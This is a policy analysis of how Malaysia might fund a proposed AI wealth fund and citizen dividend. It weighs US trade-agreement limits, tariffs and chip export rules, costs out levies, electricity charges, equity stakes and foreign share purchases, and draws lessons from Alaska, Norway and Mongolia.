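
| Design | Reading that favours Malaysia | Reading that favours the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on cloud revenue, paid into the AI wealth fund | Allowed if Malaysian and Chinese companies pay on the same terms | Forbidden for American cloud providers, whoever else pays |
| Charge on all data centres, based on electricity use | Allowed, because it is neutral and does not tax digital services | Forbidden if Americans pay most of it, or if cloud companies must pay it into a fund |
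| Ordinary company tax | Allowed | Allowed, unless a special rate singles out AI companies |
| Voluntary payment | Allowed | Forbidden if officials make approval depend on it |

The levy on cloud revenue is the riskiest charge. A low revenue threshold would help with the tax clause, because smaller Malaysian and Chinese providers would pay too. CCIA says revenue thresholds are one way a neutral-looking tax can single out American companies. But no threshold would fix the problem with the fund clause, which protects American cloud providers even if all other providers pay too.

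A charge on data centres would be easier to defend. It would apply to the use of Malaysian power, and a Malaysian or Chinese operator would pay the same rate as Google. Chinese customers also use Malaysian data centres heavily, so it would be hard to argue that the charge discriminated in practice, as long as it covered the buildings they rent. If Malaysia exempted rented buildings, or centres owned by its own government-linked companies, the Americans would have a much stronger complaint.

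Some of the largest data-centre owners are American cloud providers, which might still invoke the fund clause. They could argue that Malaysia was requiring them to pay into a domestic fund, whether it based the charge on revenue or electricity. Sending the money through the government's main account would weaken that argument.

Ordinary company tax is the safest compulsory option. Malaysia already taxes income from online business connected with activities in the country, even when a company receives the money abroad (KPMG, 2025). The United States and Malaysia have no tax treaty, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* Such treaties usually limit how far one country can tax the other's companies, so Malaysia has more freedom than many governments. The drawback is that data-centre subsidiaries report small profits.

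A truly voluntary payment breaks neither clause, because Malaysia would not be imposing or requiring anything. Google's contribution to waterworks in Negeri Sembilan shows how a company might agree to such a payment. But if officials made a grid connection depend on a donation, the company could reasonably call the donation compulsory. An optional tax break would be safer to offer in return, as it would be under Malaysian law.

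Asking for computing power instead of money might create a different problem. Under Article 3.4, Malaysia may not require American companies to "provide access to a particular technology" as a condition of doing business. MITI describes the article as protection for source code and trade secrets, and renting out time on a chip reveals neither. But the wording is broad enough for a company to object if Malaysia told it to reserve part of a data centre for local universities.

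### The tariffs proposed in November

On 25 November 2026, the day of Anwar's interview, USTR (2026) announced that it had found 14 economies, including Malaysia, responsible for "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. Their factories can produce far more than their markets need. The finding allows tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, an American law against unfair trade practices. These tariffs would partly replace those that the Supreme Court struck down, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today (2026).

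The proposed tariff rate for Malaysia is up to 18%, minus any Section 301 duties already in place. It could rise to 25% on all products if the United States found Malaysia's consultations and commitments unsatisfactory, according to yam News' *馬來西亞關稅提案最高18%，部長要守住19%上限* (2026). None of this is in effect. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027, and USTR has given no date for a final decision, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

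Malaysia's trade ministry denied that the country has any excess capacity that distorts world markets and promised an update by the first quarter of 2027 (Xinhua, *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims*, 2026). Until then, the government plans to negotiate to keep the total U.S. tariff at or below the 19% agreed earlier (Winarno, *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus*, 2026).

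The American complaint is about factories, so it has no direct connection with a charge on cloud companies. But "commitments" could include the promises in the unratified ART. Newsroom America reported that Vietnam, India and Singapore would get lower rates if they concluded reciprocal trade agreements. It listed no such reduction for Malaysia, perhaps because Malaysia has already signed one. If so, the United States is already giving Malaysia some credit for the ART and could withdraw that credit.

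If the higher tariff rate applied to RM100 billion of exports, the extra seven percentage points would come to RM7 billion a year, half of what MIDA expected data centres to contribute to the economy in 2025. American importers would pay the tariff first, but Malaysian exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. Anwar gave the RM100 billion figure for exports to the United States in a speech on 6 December. It may be too low, because MITI put them at RM198.65 billion in 2024, although exemptions could reduce the amount taxed.

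No American official appears to have threatened a tariff over the AI wealth fund. But Malaysian negotiators are trying to save a few percentage points in tariffs on all exports, so they are unlikely to welcome a new charge on Google and Microsoft before the talks end.

### Chip licences, and what Anwar told Parliament

The Trump administration also issued a rule in late 2026 to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American export licences for the most advanced chips, to prevent illegal diversion.

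Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made in the country by American companies could be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not agree to "conditions that go beyond this threshold", and in particular would not let the United States stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this in Manila, and had also told the US secretary of state and trade representative.

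The condition Anwar accepted covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the licence rule covers chips that companies want to bring into Malaysian data centres. In his reported answer, he did not say whether he would accept limits on Chinese customers renting those data centres, or whether Malaysia could charge American companies for an AI wealth fund.

His answer shows that in such disputes he is prepared to let the United States set terms for American companies, as long as it doesn't set them for everyone else. That approach would work badly for a levy. If Malaysia exempted American companies and charged the rest, the fund would lose some of its largest potential contributors, and Chinese investors would have good reason to complain.

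Anwar's other remarks that fortnight varied in firmness. On 24 November, the day before he raised the AI wealth fund, The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) quoted him on foreign investors who want help protecting their supply chains: "You pay. We are getting smart as a business." Six days later, he said Malaysia was not yet in a position to be rigid in trade with the United States or China, according to The Star's *Pragmatic approach needed in trade with US and China, says Anwar* (2026).

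On 6 December, Prime Minister Anwar said he had sent the trade minister and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers how the American restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He said "we are still negotiating" and that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen Malaysia's case (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

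### More room to ask for money, or less?

Malaysia has less room to impose a levy on American cloud revenue than it had a few months earlier. The United States can now respond by raising a tariff it hasn't finalised or by delaying chip licences. Under Article 5.2 of the ART, the United States may consider Malaysia's cooperation on security when it administers export controls. The article doesn't mention taxes, but a data-centre owner waiting for chips would not want to risk a levy delaying them.

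The licence rule weakens Malaysia's position less with the companies themselves, because Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the obvious alternatives to Johor, face the same requirement. A company that moved to one of them to avoid a Malaysian charge would gain no advantage on licences, although it could move outside the region.

The rule could make a neutral charge harder to defend over time. If Chinese companies lose access to advanced chips and rent less space in Malaysia, American companies will make up a larger share of the industry. They would then pay a larger share of any charge on data centres, even at the same rate, and could argue more convincingly that the charge discriminated against them in practice. A charge based on electricity use that also covered data centres without advanced chips would reduce this risk.

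Malaysia's negotiators could also use the talks to seek a written statement that the fund clause refers only to the USP Fund and does not cover a charge on all data centres. Trump has called for a data-centre "dividend" himself, so his officials could not easily object to the principle. They might want a concession in return, and asking could prompt a refusal that Malaysia would otherwise have avoided. But it would be better to learn the American position before Parliament passed a levy than after companies had begun to pay it.

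If the talks finish by the end of March 2027, about five months will remain before the likely election period around National Day. In the meantime, the two ministries could study a charge that applies to every data centre, and wait to announce any rate until the tariff is settled.

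## Where could the money come from, and how much would each citizen receive?

The government has published no funding plan for the AI wealth fund, so the six designs below are only possibilities. Charges on companies in Malaysia might give each citizen between a few ringgit and about RM40 (US$10) a year. A much larger dividend would need either very high charges or a huge fund, which taxpayers would mostly have to finance.

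### Two formulas

If the government pays out the income as it arrives, the calculation is:

yearly dividend = rate × base ÷ number of citizens

The base is whatever the government charges, such as revenue or units of electricity. If the government saves the money first and pays out only a percentage of the fund, the calculation becomes:

yearly dividend = payout rate × value of the fund ÷ number of citizens

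Malaysia had 31.0 million citizens in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Demographic Statistics Malaysia, Second Quarter 2026*. An income of RM1 billion a year would give each citizen about RM32. To pay each citizen RM100 a year, the government would need RM3.1 billion a year, which a fund of about RM78 billion would provide at a payout rate of 4%.

Google plans to invest RM61.1 billion in Malaysia. If a fund owned assets worth that much and paid out 4% of their value annually, each citizen would receive about RM79 a year. Malaysia will not own Google's data centres, however, and much of the money will be spent on servers that need replacing after a few years.

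The table shows one version of each design. Where income depends on the size of the industry, it assumes 4,000 megawatts of data centres, the top of AMRO's projected range for 2029 and at least four times the capacity at the end of 2025. It also assumes each 100 megawatts resembles the Johor example, which uses 613 million kilowatt-hours a year and makes RM50 million before tax.

| Design | Rate and base | Yearly income | Per citizen |
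|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on online services | 3% of RM20 billion in sales | RM600 million | RM19 |
| Electricity charge | 5 sen per kilowatt-hour | RM1.2 billion | RM40 |
| Share of company tax | A quarter of data centres' tax, at the full 24% rate | RM120 million | RM4 |
| Equity stakes | 10% of the profit from 3,000 megawatts of new data centres | RM114 million | RM4 |
| Starting sum from the budget | 4% of RM10 billion | RM400 million | RM13 |
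| Global AI shares | 4% of RM77.5 billion | RM3.1 billion | RM100 |

The last two rows leave out the cost of putting the money into the fund. All the other designs together would pay each citizen less than RM70 a year.

### A levy on AI or cloud revenue

This levy would take a percentage of what companies earn by selling AI or cloud services to customers in Malaysia. There seems to be no official figure for those sales, but the existing service tax on foreign online services offers a rough guide. It raised RM1.6 billion in 2024, mostly at a rate of 8%, so the taxable sales were about RM20 billion. A 3% levy on all those sales would raise about RM600 million.

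But those sales include films, games, advertising and ordinary software. If AI and cloud services made up a quarter of the total, a 3% levy on them would raise RM150 million, or less than RM5 per citizen. The market and AI's share of it have probably grown since 2024, so the true figure may lie between RM5 and RM19.

Malaysian customers would probably bear most of the levy's cost. When every supplier faces the same levy, each can raise its prices without losing customers to the others. A clinic that spends RM10,000 a year on cloud software might pay another RM300. Malaysians would then partly be getting their own money back through the dividend, although people who use little AI would receive more than they paid in higher prices.

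The income would be fairly steady, since most businesses pay for these services by subscription. But the base would be hard to define. If a supplier sells an office package with an AI assistant for RM100 a month, it can claim that the assistant accounts for only RM5 of the price. A broader levy on all cloud software would avoid that dispute but would cover many products that have little to do with AI. A large Malaysian company could also try to avoid the levy by buying its software through an office in Singapore. If American cloud companies had to pay directly into the fund, the levy could break Malaysia's promise to the United States in the ART.

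### A charge on data-centre electricity

A charge per kilowatt-hour is simpler because it is based on a meter reading. A charge of 5 sen would add about 11% to the average base tariff of 45 sen and would be roughly seven times the existing charge for renewable energy. The Johor data centre would pay RM31 million a year.

The dividend depends heavily on how many data centres Malaysia has. The table shows the yearly amount each citizen would receive if the government paid out all the income.

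| Charge per kilowatt-hour | With 1,000 megawatts | With 4,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sen | RM2 | RM8 |
| 5 sen | RM10 | RM40 |
| 12.6 sen | RM25 | RM100 |

An RM100 dividend would therefore require a 28% rise in the price of electricity even after the industry had quadrupled. With the capacity at the end of 2025, the charge would have to be about 50 sen, which would more than double the bill.

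Foreign companies and their customers would bear more of this charge than of a levy on sales in Malaysia. The parent company pays the Johor subsidiary's costs plus 5%, so it would cover the RM31 million and a little more. It could accept a lower profit or raise its prices, but it sells AI services worldwide, so only some of the customers paying those prices would be in Malaysia. An independent operator that rents space to several customers would usually pass the charge on to them. Malaysian firms that use local data centres would therefore bear some of the cost, whereas they might bear nearly all of the cost of the cloud levy.

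Income from a working data centre would hardly vary from month to month, because the computers run day and night. The industry's growth is less certain. The Star's *Southeast Asia's data boom faces energy squeeze* (2026) reported that turmoil in the Middle East was squeezing supplies of imported gas and threatening to stall construction across Southeast Asia. If construction stalled, Malaysia might stay closer to 1,000 megawatts than 4,000 for some years.

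Inflation would also reduce the real value of the charge. If prices kept rising at the June 2026 rate of 1.9% a year, 5 sen would buy about 17% less after ten years. The law could avoid this by raising the charge in line with prices.

Companies could avoid a charge on TNB's bills by generating their own electricity. In October, The Star's *Power shift* (2026) described a recent government suggestion that data centres do this. Few sites could generate all their own power, but even a partial switch would reduce the fund's income. The charge should therefore apply to all the electricity a data centre uses, whoever generates it.

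New projects could go elsewhere. In the earlier example, a company saved RM30 million a year by building in Johor rather than Indonesia, and a 5-sen charge would cancel that saving. The same company would be very unlikely to abandon a finished building over RM31 million. A modest charge announced well in advance is therefore safer than a high one, particularly since Anwar is already considering higher tariffs for data centres. If a company can afford only an extra 5 sen, the government can't collect that amount once to reduce households' bills and again to fund their dividends.

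### A share of company tax

The government could promise the fund a fixed share of the company tax that data centres already pay. This would create no new tax for companies to oppose or for the United States to call discriminatory, but the tax base is small. With 4,000 megawatts in operation and every owner paying the full 24%, the tax would raise RM480 million a year, and a quarter of that would give each citizen RM4. If every owner paid the incentive rate of 10%, each citizen would get less than RM2.

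Including electronics factories, telecoms and software would raise much more. Employees received about a third of the technology sector's income in 2024, which left roughly RM179 billion for everything else. Much of that goes to replacing worn-out equipment and paying interest. If one-fifth of it were profit taxed at 24%, the tax would be RM8.6 billion, and 10% of that would give each citizen RM28. But most of this tax would have little connection with AI, and the government already spends it.

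The last point also applies to tax from data centres. When the treasury moves RM120 million into an AI wealth fund, it has RM120 million less for schools, hospitals or debt. Other taxpayers or users of public services bear the cost, while the companies pay the same as before. Committing a fixed share of this tax to the fund may still be worthwhile, because it would give citizens a stake in the sector's growth and politicians a reason to ask why data centres pay so little tax.

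Company profits usually vary more than electricity use. A subsidiary that is paid its costs plus 5% is an exception, but its foreign parent sets the 5%, within limits the tax authorities will accept. To reduce the tax, the parent could argue for 4%, which would cut the Johor subsidiary's profit by RM10 million.

### Equity stakes in new data centres

Malaysia could ask for part-ownership of a new data centre in return for public land or a grid connection. Grid connections are scarce, so companies might give up a stake to get one.

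A 10% stake in the Johor subsidiary would bring in at most RM3.8 million a year, or 12 sen per citizen. If Malaysia obtained a 10% stake in all 3,000 megawatts of capacity still to come, the income would be RM114 million. That is less than a tenth of what the electricity charge would raise in the same year.

The public would bear some of the cost along with the other shareholders, because it would give up land or power that it could have sold. Suppose Johor exchanged land worth RM100 million for the stake that pays RM3.8 million. If it instead sold the land and invested the money at 6%, it would earn RM6 million. The stake would be the better deal only if it rose in value or the subsidiary became more profitable. Discounted electricity has a similar cost, since TNB would have to recover the discount from its other customers or its shareholders, who include Malaysia's savings funds.

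A minority shareholder also has little control over when a company pays a dividend. The parent could reduce the fee it pays the subsidiary, lend it money at a high interest rate, or put the servers in another company, leaving the fund with a share in an empty building. A contract could rule out each of these, but officials would have to foresee them.

Stakes make more sense in Malaysian operators that rent out data-centre space, because their profits come from local rents and no parent company buys everything they produce. For centres that belong to Google or Microsoft, it would be better to keep the land in public ownership and charge a rent that rises with electricity use. This would provide a growing income without anyone needing to examine the subsidiary's accounts. However, the rent would go to the state government, which would have to agree to share it.

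### A starting sum from the budget

Parliament could also put money from the budget into the fund. This is the quickest way to give the fund assets, and companies could not avoid it or complain about it.

But the government already spends more than it collects. Malaysia's Ministry of Finance forecast federal revenue of RM343.1 billion for 2026 and a deficit of 3.5% of GDP. New borrowing was RM75.6 billion in 2025, according to the ministry's pre-budget statement, so borrowing the table's RM10 billion as well would have raised the total by 13%. At an interest rate of 4%, the debt would cost taxpayers RM400 million a year, the same amount the fund would pay out. The country would gain only if the investments earned more than the interest. It would gain RM200 million a year, or about RM6 per citizen, at a 6% return, and lose the same amount at 2%.

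The government could instead use savings from existing programmes. Malaysia's Ministry of Finance estimates that limiting subsidies to people who qualify for them saves around RM15.5 billion a year. A fifth of that would pay every citizen RM100. However, the ministry says these savings are already helping to cover a fuel subsidy bill that could reach RM40 billion in 2026.

For the starting sum to share gains from AI, the fund would have to invest it in assets that benefit from AI. If the fund bought government bonds or office blocks instead, Malaysians would receive a small dividend funded by their own taxes.

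### Buying shares in AI companies abroad

The fund could buy shares in chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers around the world. The argument for this is that taxing the Johor subsidiary's profit would not capture the gains if its parent's AI models succeed, because the subsidiary makes the same profit whether they succeed or fail. A shareholder in the parent shares in its earnings from customers in every country.

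Foreign shares would also provide a kind of insurance. If AI replaced many Malaysian workers, the companies selling it would probably be doing well, so the fund could pay households more when they needed it. A charge on local data centres would help much less, because the AI that replaces a worker in Penang could be running in a data centre in Texas.

But Malaysia would have to buy these shares, whereas Sanders' fund would receive them free. The market price already includes the profits that investors expect. If AI companies did exactly as well as expected, the fund would earn no more than it would from other investments with similar risk. It would earn more only if they did better than expected.

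A meaningful stake would be very expensive. Malaysians make up about 0.37% of the world's population. If half the value of the companies in Sanders' bill is US$7 trillion, a 0.37% stake in those companies would cost about US$52 billion (RM213 billion), more than 60% of a year's federal revenue. At a 4% payout rate, it would support a dividend of about RM275 per citizen. Even a dividend of RM100 would require RM78 billion, more than the government borrowed in 2025.

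Much of the payout would also have to come from selling shares. Because large technology companies pay small dividends, a fund with a 4% payout rate would sell roughly 3% of its holdings each year. That is sustainable while prices rise. After a crash, the fund would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount, leaving it with fewer when prices recovered.

Shares can take many years to recover from such a crash. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Internet use grew throughout those years, but people who had predicted that growth still lost money on the shares. AI shares could also fall while AI use grows, if competition pushes down the price of AI services and most of the benefit goes to users.

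A fund with RM10 billion in AI shares would grow to RM40 billion if the shares rose by 15% a year for ten years, and the yearly dividend would grow from RM13 to RM52 per citizen. If the shares instead lost half their value, the dividend would fall from RM13 to about RM6. Basing the dividend on the fund's average value over five years would soften a sudden fall. The dividend would drop by 10% instead of 50% in the first year after the shares halved, but it would keep dropping if prices stayed low.

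The fund would also face currency risk, because it would own mostly dollar assets and pay dividends in ringgit. The ringgit rose by around 10.2% against the dollar in 2025, so a share whose dollar price stayed the same lost about 9% of its value in ringgit. Foreign taxes could also reduce the fund's income. The United States normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to investors from countries without a tax treaty, although it exempts many funds owned by foreign governments.

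Buying foreign shares would also run against current policy. In his October budget speech, Anwar said that GLICs would put RM25 billion into domestic investments to strengthen Malaysian companies, according to The Star. A minister would have to explain why one public fund was investing in California while others had been told to invest at home. The minister could argue that Malaysians already depend on their own economy for wages, homes and public services, so a fund that invests elsewhere spreads the risk, but that argument may be unpopular during an election.

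A fund that bought shares in large companies across many industries would be safer than one that bought only AI companies. AI firms make up a large part of world share indexes, and the rest includes banks, drugmakers and manufacturers that may profit from using AI. The broader fund would gain less if AI developers did very well, but its managers wouldn't need to guess which developers would succeed.

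The government could tax the electricity used by local data centres and spend the revenue on shares in foreign AI companies. The tax would raise money without borrowing, but on its own it would give Malaysia no stake in AI companies. Buying shares would provide that stake and make the fund less dependent on the data centres in Johor.

### Ten years of saving

Suppose the government collected the 5-sen electricity charge and invested all of it. In the low case, Malaysia averages 2,000 megawatts of data centres and the fund earns 2% a year, barely more than inflation. In the high case, it has 4,000 megawatts from the start, which is generous, and the fund earns 6%. For comparison, Malaysia's Ministry of Finance reported that in 2025 the EPF paid its members 6.15% and Amanah Saham Bumiputera, a large PNB unit trust for Malays and indigenous groups, paid 5.75%.

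The yearly contribution is RM613 million in the low case and RM1.23 billion in the high case. If each contribution arrives at the end of the year and nothing leaves the fund, then:

fund value = yearly contribution × ((1 + return)^years − 1) ÷ return

The dividend columns show what each citizen would receive if payments began at that point, at a payout rate of 4%.

| After | Fund, low case | Dividend, low case | Fund, high case | Dividend, high case |
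|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | RM0.6 billion | RM0.80 | RM1.2 billion | RM1.60 |
| 5 years | RM3.2 billion | RM4 | RM6.9 billion | RM9 |
| 10 years | RM6.7 billion | RM9 | RM16.2 billion | RM21 |
| 20 years | RM14.9 billion | RM19 | RM45.1 billion | RM58 |

If the government paid out the same income every year instead of saving it, each citizen would receive RM20 a year in the low case and RM40 in the high case, starting immediately. The saved fund's annual dividend would take about 21 years to reach that amount in the low case and 16 years in the high case. After ten years of saving, citizens would have received nothing, and the dividend they could then expect would be about half the annual payment they had given up.

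Citizens would, however, own a fund worth RM521 each in the high case, compared with total payments of RM396 under the immediate dividend. If the data centres closed in the eleventh year, the fund would keep paying, but the immediate dividend would stop.

### Paying soon or saving first

The usual reason for saving is that the income won't last. A government that sells oil ends up with less oil, so it makes sense to invest some of the money. Malaysia, by contrast, can go on supplying data centres with power and land for as long as companies want them. But the demand may be temporary, which is a fairly good reason to save at least part of the income. Chips become more efficient, owners replace their servers every few years, and other countries are competing for the same projects.

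There are also good reasons to pay soon. Malaysians will probably be richer in twenty years, so saving everything would take money from poorer people today and give it to richer people later. Jobs may also change quickly. TalentCorp's estimate of affected jobs covered only three to five years, and a fund that had saved for five years could pay each citizen only RM4 to RM9.

Voters may find it hard to trust a fund that pays nothing for a decade. Malaysia would hold at least two general elections in that time, and a new government could spend the savings on something else. Regular payments give people a reason to object if a government tries to do this. They can also tempt politicians to promise larger payments than the fund can afford, especially just before an election.

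The government's debt weakens the argument for saving the money in a fund. A government that invests RM1.2 billion while borrowing more than RM70 billion is, in effect, borrowing to invest. It could instead use the charge to borrow less and avoid the interest, with no risk. A fund is better only if its return is reliably higher than the interest rate, or if politicians would otherwise spend the money. The second condition is probably more realistic.

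A reasonable compromise would be for the government to pay out half of the electricity charge and save the rest. Each citizen would then receive RM10 to RM20 a year from the beginning, and after ten years the fund could add another RM4 to RM10. The payments would be small, but people would get some money early and the fund would still grow.

The payout rate should depend on what the fund earns. A fund that earns 6% a year when inflation is 2% can pay out 4% a year and keep its purchasing power. If it earned only 2%, the same payout would shrink the fund unless new contributions made up the difference. A fixed 4% is therefore a sensible starting point for a broad portfolio of shares but too high for one that holds mostly cash and bonds.

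### The comparison with existing cash aid

Malaysia's current aid is far larger than any of these dividends. The two main programmes are Sumbangan Tunai Rahmah (STR), which pays cash to lower-income people, and Sumbangan Asas Rahmah (SARA), which gives credit for basic goods. The Star reported that their combined budget will rise from RM15 billion in 2026 to RM16 billion in 2027. The increase alone equals RM32 per citizen, which is more than most of the designs would pay.

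All STR recipients, up to nine million people, will get SARA credit of up to RM150 a month in 2027, or up to RM1,800 over the year, according to BTS Media's *Peruntukan STR dan Sara dinaikkan kepada RM16 bilion pada 2027* (2026). Up to 13 million other adults will receive RM100 twice, before the Aidilfitri festival and around National Day. A RM40 dividend funded by an electricity charge would add a fifth to the RM200 a middle-income adult receives, but very little to what a poor adult receives.

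The government also plans to spend more than RM80 billion on subsidies, aid and incentives in 2027, about half of it on fuel. In August, the subsidy on the most common type of petrol was RM1.63 a litre, so a yearly dividend of RM40 would equal the subsidy on about 25 litres, which is less than a full tank for many cars.

Malaysia also has a precedent for paying nearly everyone. In 2025, the government marked National Day by giving every adult SARA credit for the first time (Sarawak Tribune, 2025). People used their identity cards to spend it on essentials. An AI dividend could use the same system and would cost little to deliver. Unlike the credit, it could be paid in cash, and it would come from a source meant to last longer than one budget.

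Poorer Malaysians would be much worse off if an AI dividend replaced the present aid. Dividing the whole RM16 billion equally would give each citizen RM516, far below the RM1,800 of SARA credit that an STR recipient can get. A flat RM40 payment on top of that aid would reduce inequality slightly, since the money matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. The same RM1.2 billion would do more to address the problem Anwar raised if it went only to the nine million STR recipients, who would get about RM136 each.

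## What have citizen dividends achieved elsewhere?

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. The payments have probably reduced poverty, and the main study of their effect on work found no fall in employment. Mongolia paid every citizen from 2010 to 2012 but stopped because the payments cost far more than its mines brought in. Norway has by far the largest fund of the three but pays no personal dividend. All three funds began with money from oil or minerals, which a state usually owns, whereas Malaysia doesn't own the AI models that run in its data centres.

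### How Alaska turns oil into a dividend

In the 1970s, Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly US$900 million from new oil fields. Voters responded by creating the Permanent Fund, partly to limit such spending, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). The state constitution requires the fund to receive at least 25% of Alaska's mineral royalties, which are the share of production that oil companies owe the state as landowner. A later law raised the fund's share to 50% for leases issued after 1979.

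The state can invest these deposits, known as the principal, but can't spend them. Interest, company dividends and profits from selling investments go into a second account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend with a simple majority vote. Since 2018 a state law has capped the yearly withdrawal at 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. For the financial year ending in June 2027, that average is US$79.9 billion, so the state can withdraw about US$4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

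An older law's formula would set aside roughly a tenth of the fund's realised income over five years for the dividend. The fund realised US$25.0 billion in the latest five years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*, so each of about 685,000 recipients would get some US$3,650. In 2026 they received US$1,200, including US$200 for energy costs, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

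The gap dates from 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend. Opponents sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula does not bind the legislature, according to Commonwealth North's *What's New*. The dividend now competes with schools and health care in every budget. The 2026 budget was expected to have a surplus of US$40 million, Mark Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent. Paying the full formula amount would have turned that into a deficit of more than US$1.5 billion.

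The payments have therefore become hard to predict. Residents received more than US$3,200 in 2022 but only US$1,000 in 2025, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The amount depends on politics as well as the state of the budget. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, the Juneau Empire reported in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

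### Work and poverty in Alaska

A common worry about a citizen dividend is that people will work less. Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the payment, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare Alaskans who got it with those who didn't. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, weighted to resemble Alaska in employment, age, education and industry before the dividend began.

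Between 1982 and 2014, the share of people in work differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the real and synthetic Alaskas. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so a large drop in employment is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, mainly among married women. Some may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job after not working.

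Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly cancelled out. They calculated from studies of lottery winners that the extra income alone would reduce employment by 1.7 points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which hire more staff, and this would raise employment by about 1.0 point. The study's main weakness is that Alaska is unusual. For example, it abolished its income tax in 1980, which might have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect. The researchers looked for a jump in employment after the tax ended and found none.

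Alaska's dividend has probably reduced poverty, because the average household received about US$3,900 a year, a large sum for a poor family, though Jones and Marinescu did not measure this effect. The benefit would be smaller if the state had cut other help for the poor to pay for the dividend. They found no significant change in Alaska's welfare spending, but the states they compared Alaska with were a poor match on this measure.

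Such large payments are a poor guide to the effects of RM40 a year. The average Alaskan dividend in the study was about US$1,500 per person, roughly 150 times as much. The dividend that data centres could fund in Malaysia would be too small to discourage work or to lift many families out of poverty.

### Norway pays for services instead

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. The state also owns shares in oil fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. The state puts all of its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad and was worth about US$2 trillion at the end of 2025.

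Each year, Norway's parliament withdraws enough from the fund to cover the gap between the government's spending and its income from sources other than oil. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, withdrawals should on average match the return the fund expects to earn after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% and has used 3% since 2017. Withdrawals can exceed this rate in a recession and should stay below it in a boom. When oil prices collapsed, the fund let Norway avoid sudden cuts. 2016 was the first year the government took more out of the fund than it put in.

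Norway's fund could pay each Norwegian about US$10,700 a year by distributing 3% of its value, nearly nine times Alaska's latest dividend. Norwegians instead get the money as public services and lower taxes. This lets the government spend more on people who are ill, old or out of work, but the approach depends on voters trusting the state to spend well. Norwegians also get no yearly payment to remind them that the fund is theirs.

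For Malaysia, the Norwegian approach has a practical advantage while the fund is small. The RM620 million needed to pay every citizen RM20 could have a more noticeable effect if the government spent it on a single programme, such as retraining 62,000 workers at RM10,000 each.

### Mongolia's promises

Mongolia's dividend began with the 2008 election campaign, when copper prices were high. One of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugriks. The other called this unaffordable, then offered 1.5 million (US$1,283). Neither explained how it would pay, and the larger promise would have cost about 65% of annual GDP, according to *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015). The parties formed a coalition and adopted the larger figure.

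Mongolia's government created a Human Development Fund to collect mining income and distribute it. Each citizen received 120,000 tugriks (US$89) in 2010, then 21,000 a month from January 2011 to June 2012. The cash payments totalled about 500,000 tugriks, a third of what the government had promised. It agreed to provide the rest in other forms, such as tuition fees and housing deposits.

Even the reduced payments cost almost twice what the fund collected from mines in 2010. In 2011 the fund spent close to 800 billion tugriks and collected about 300 billion. The government covered the difference with loans and advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 it also took US$310 million from Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state-owned coal company, which left the company technically insolvent. People protested whenever a payment was late, so the government had little chance to slow the payments.

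The money did help the poor. Yeung and Howes estimate that 33.7% of Mongolians were below the lower of two poverty lines in 2011, and that 47.1% would have been without the payments. For the poorest tenth, the cash equalled 70% of what they would otherwise have consumed. These estimates assume that people spent all the money and did not work less, and they ignore any effect on prices. Inflation was high in those years, so the true benefit was probably smaller.

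*Financing social protection through taxation of natural resources* (2016), by the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, is less critical of Mongolia's scheme than Yeung and Howes, who call it a failure. It credits Mongolia with redistributing mineral wealth and suggests adding a stabilisation fund, which would save money when copper prices were high and release it when they fell. Such a fund would have helped when prices fell, but the promised payments exceeded mining income even when prices were high.

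The universal payments ended after the 2012 election, but payments to children continued. The fund left debts of 1.07 trillion tugriks, which its successor finished paying off in 2019, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

In 2011, Mongolia also gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the same coal company that the government drained a year later. Owners could sell them only to the state, and many did. About a third of Mongolians still had all of theirs when the company announced a dividend of up to 96,480 tugriks (US$34) in 2020. One useful side effect was that citizens began to demand open shareholder meetings and better information about the company, but the state still held almost 85% of it and made the decisions.

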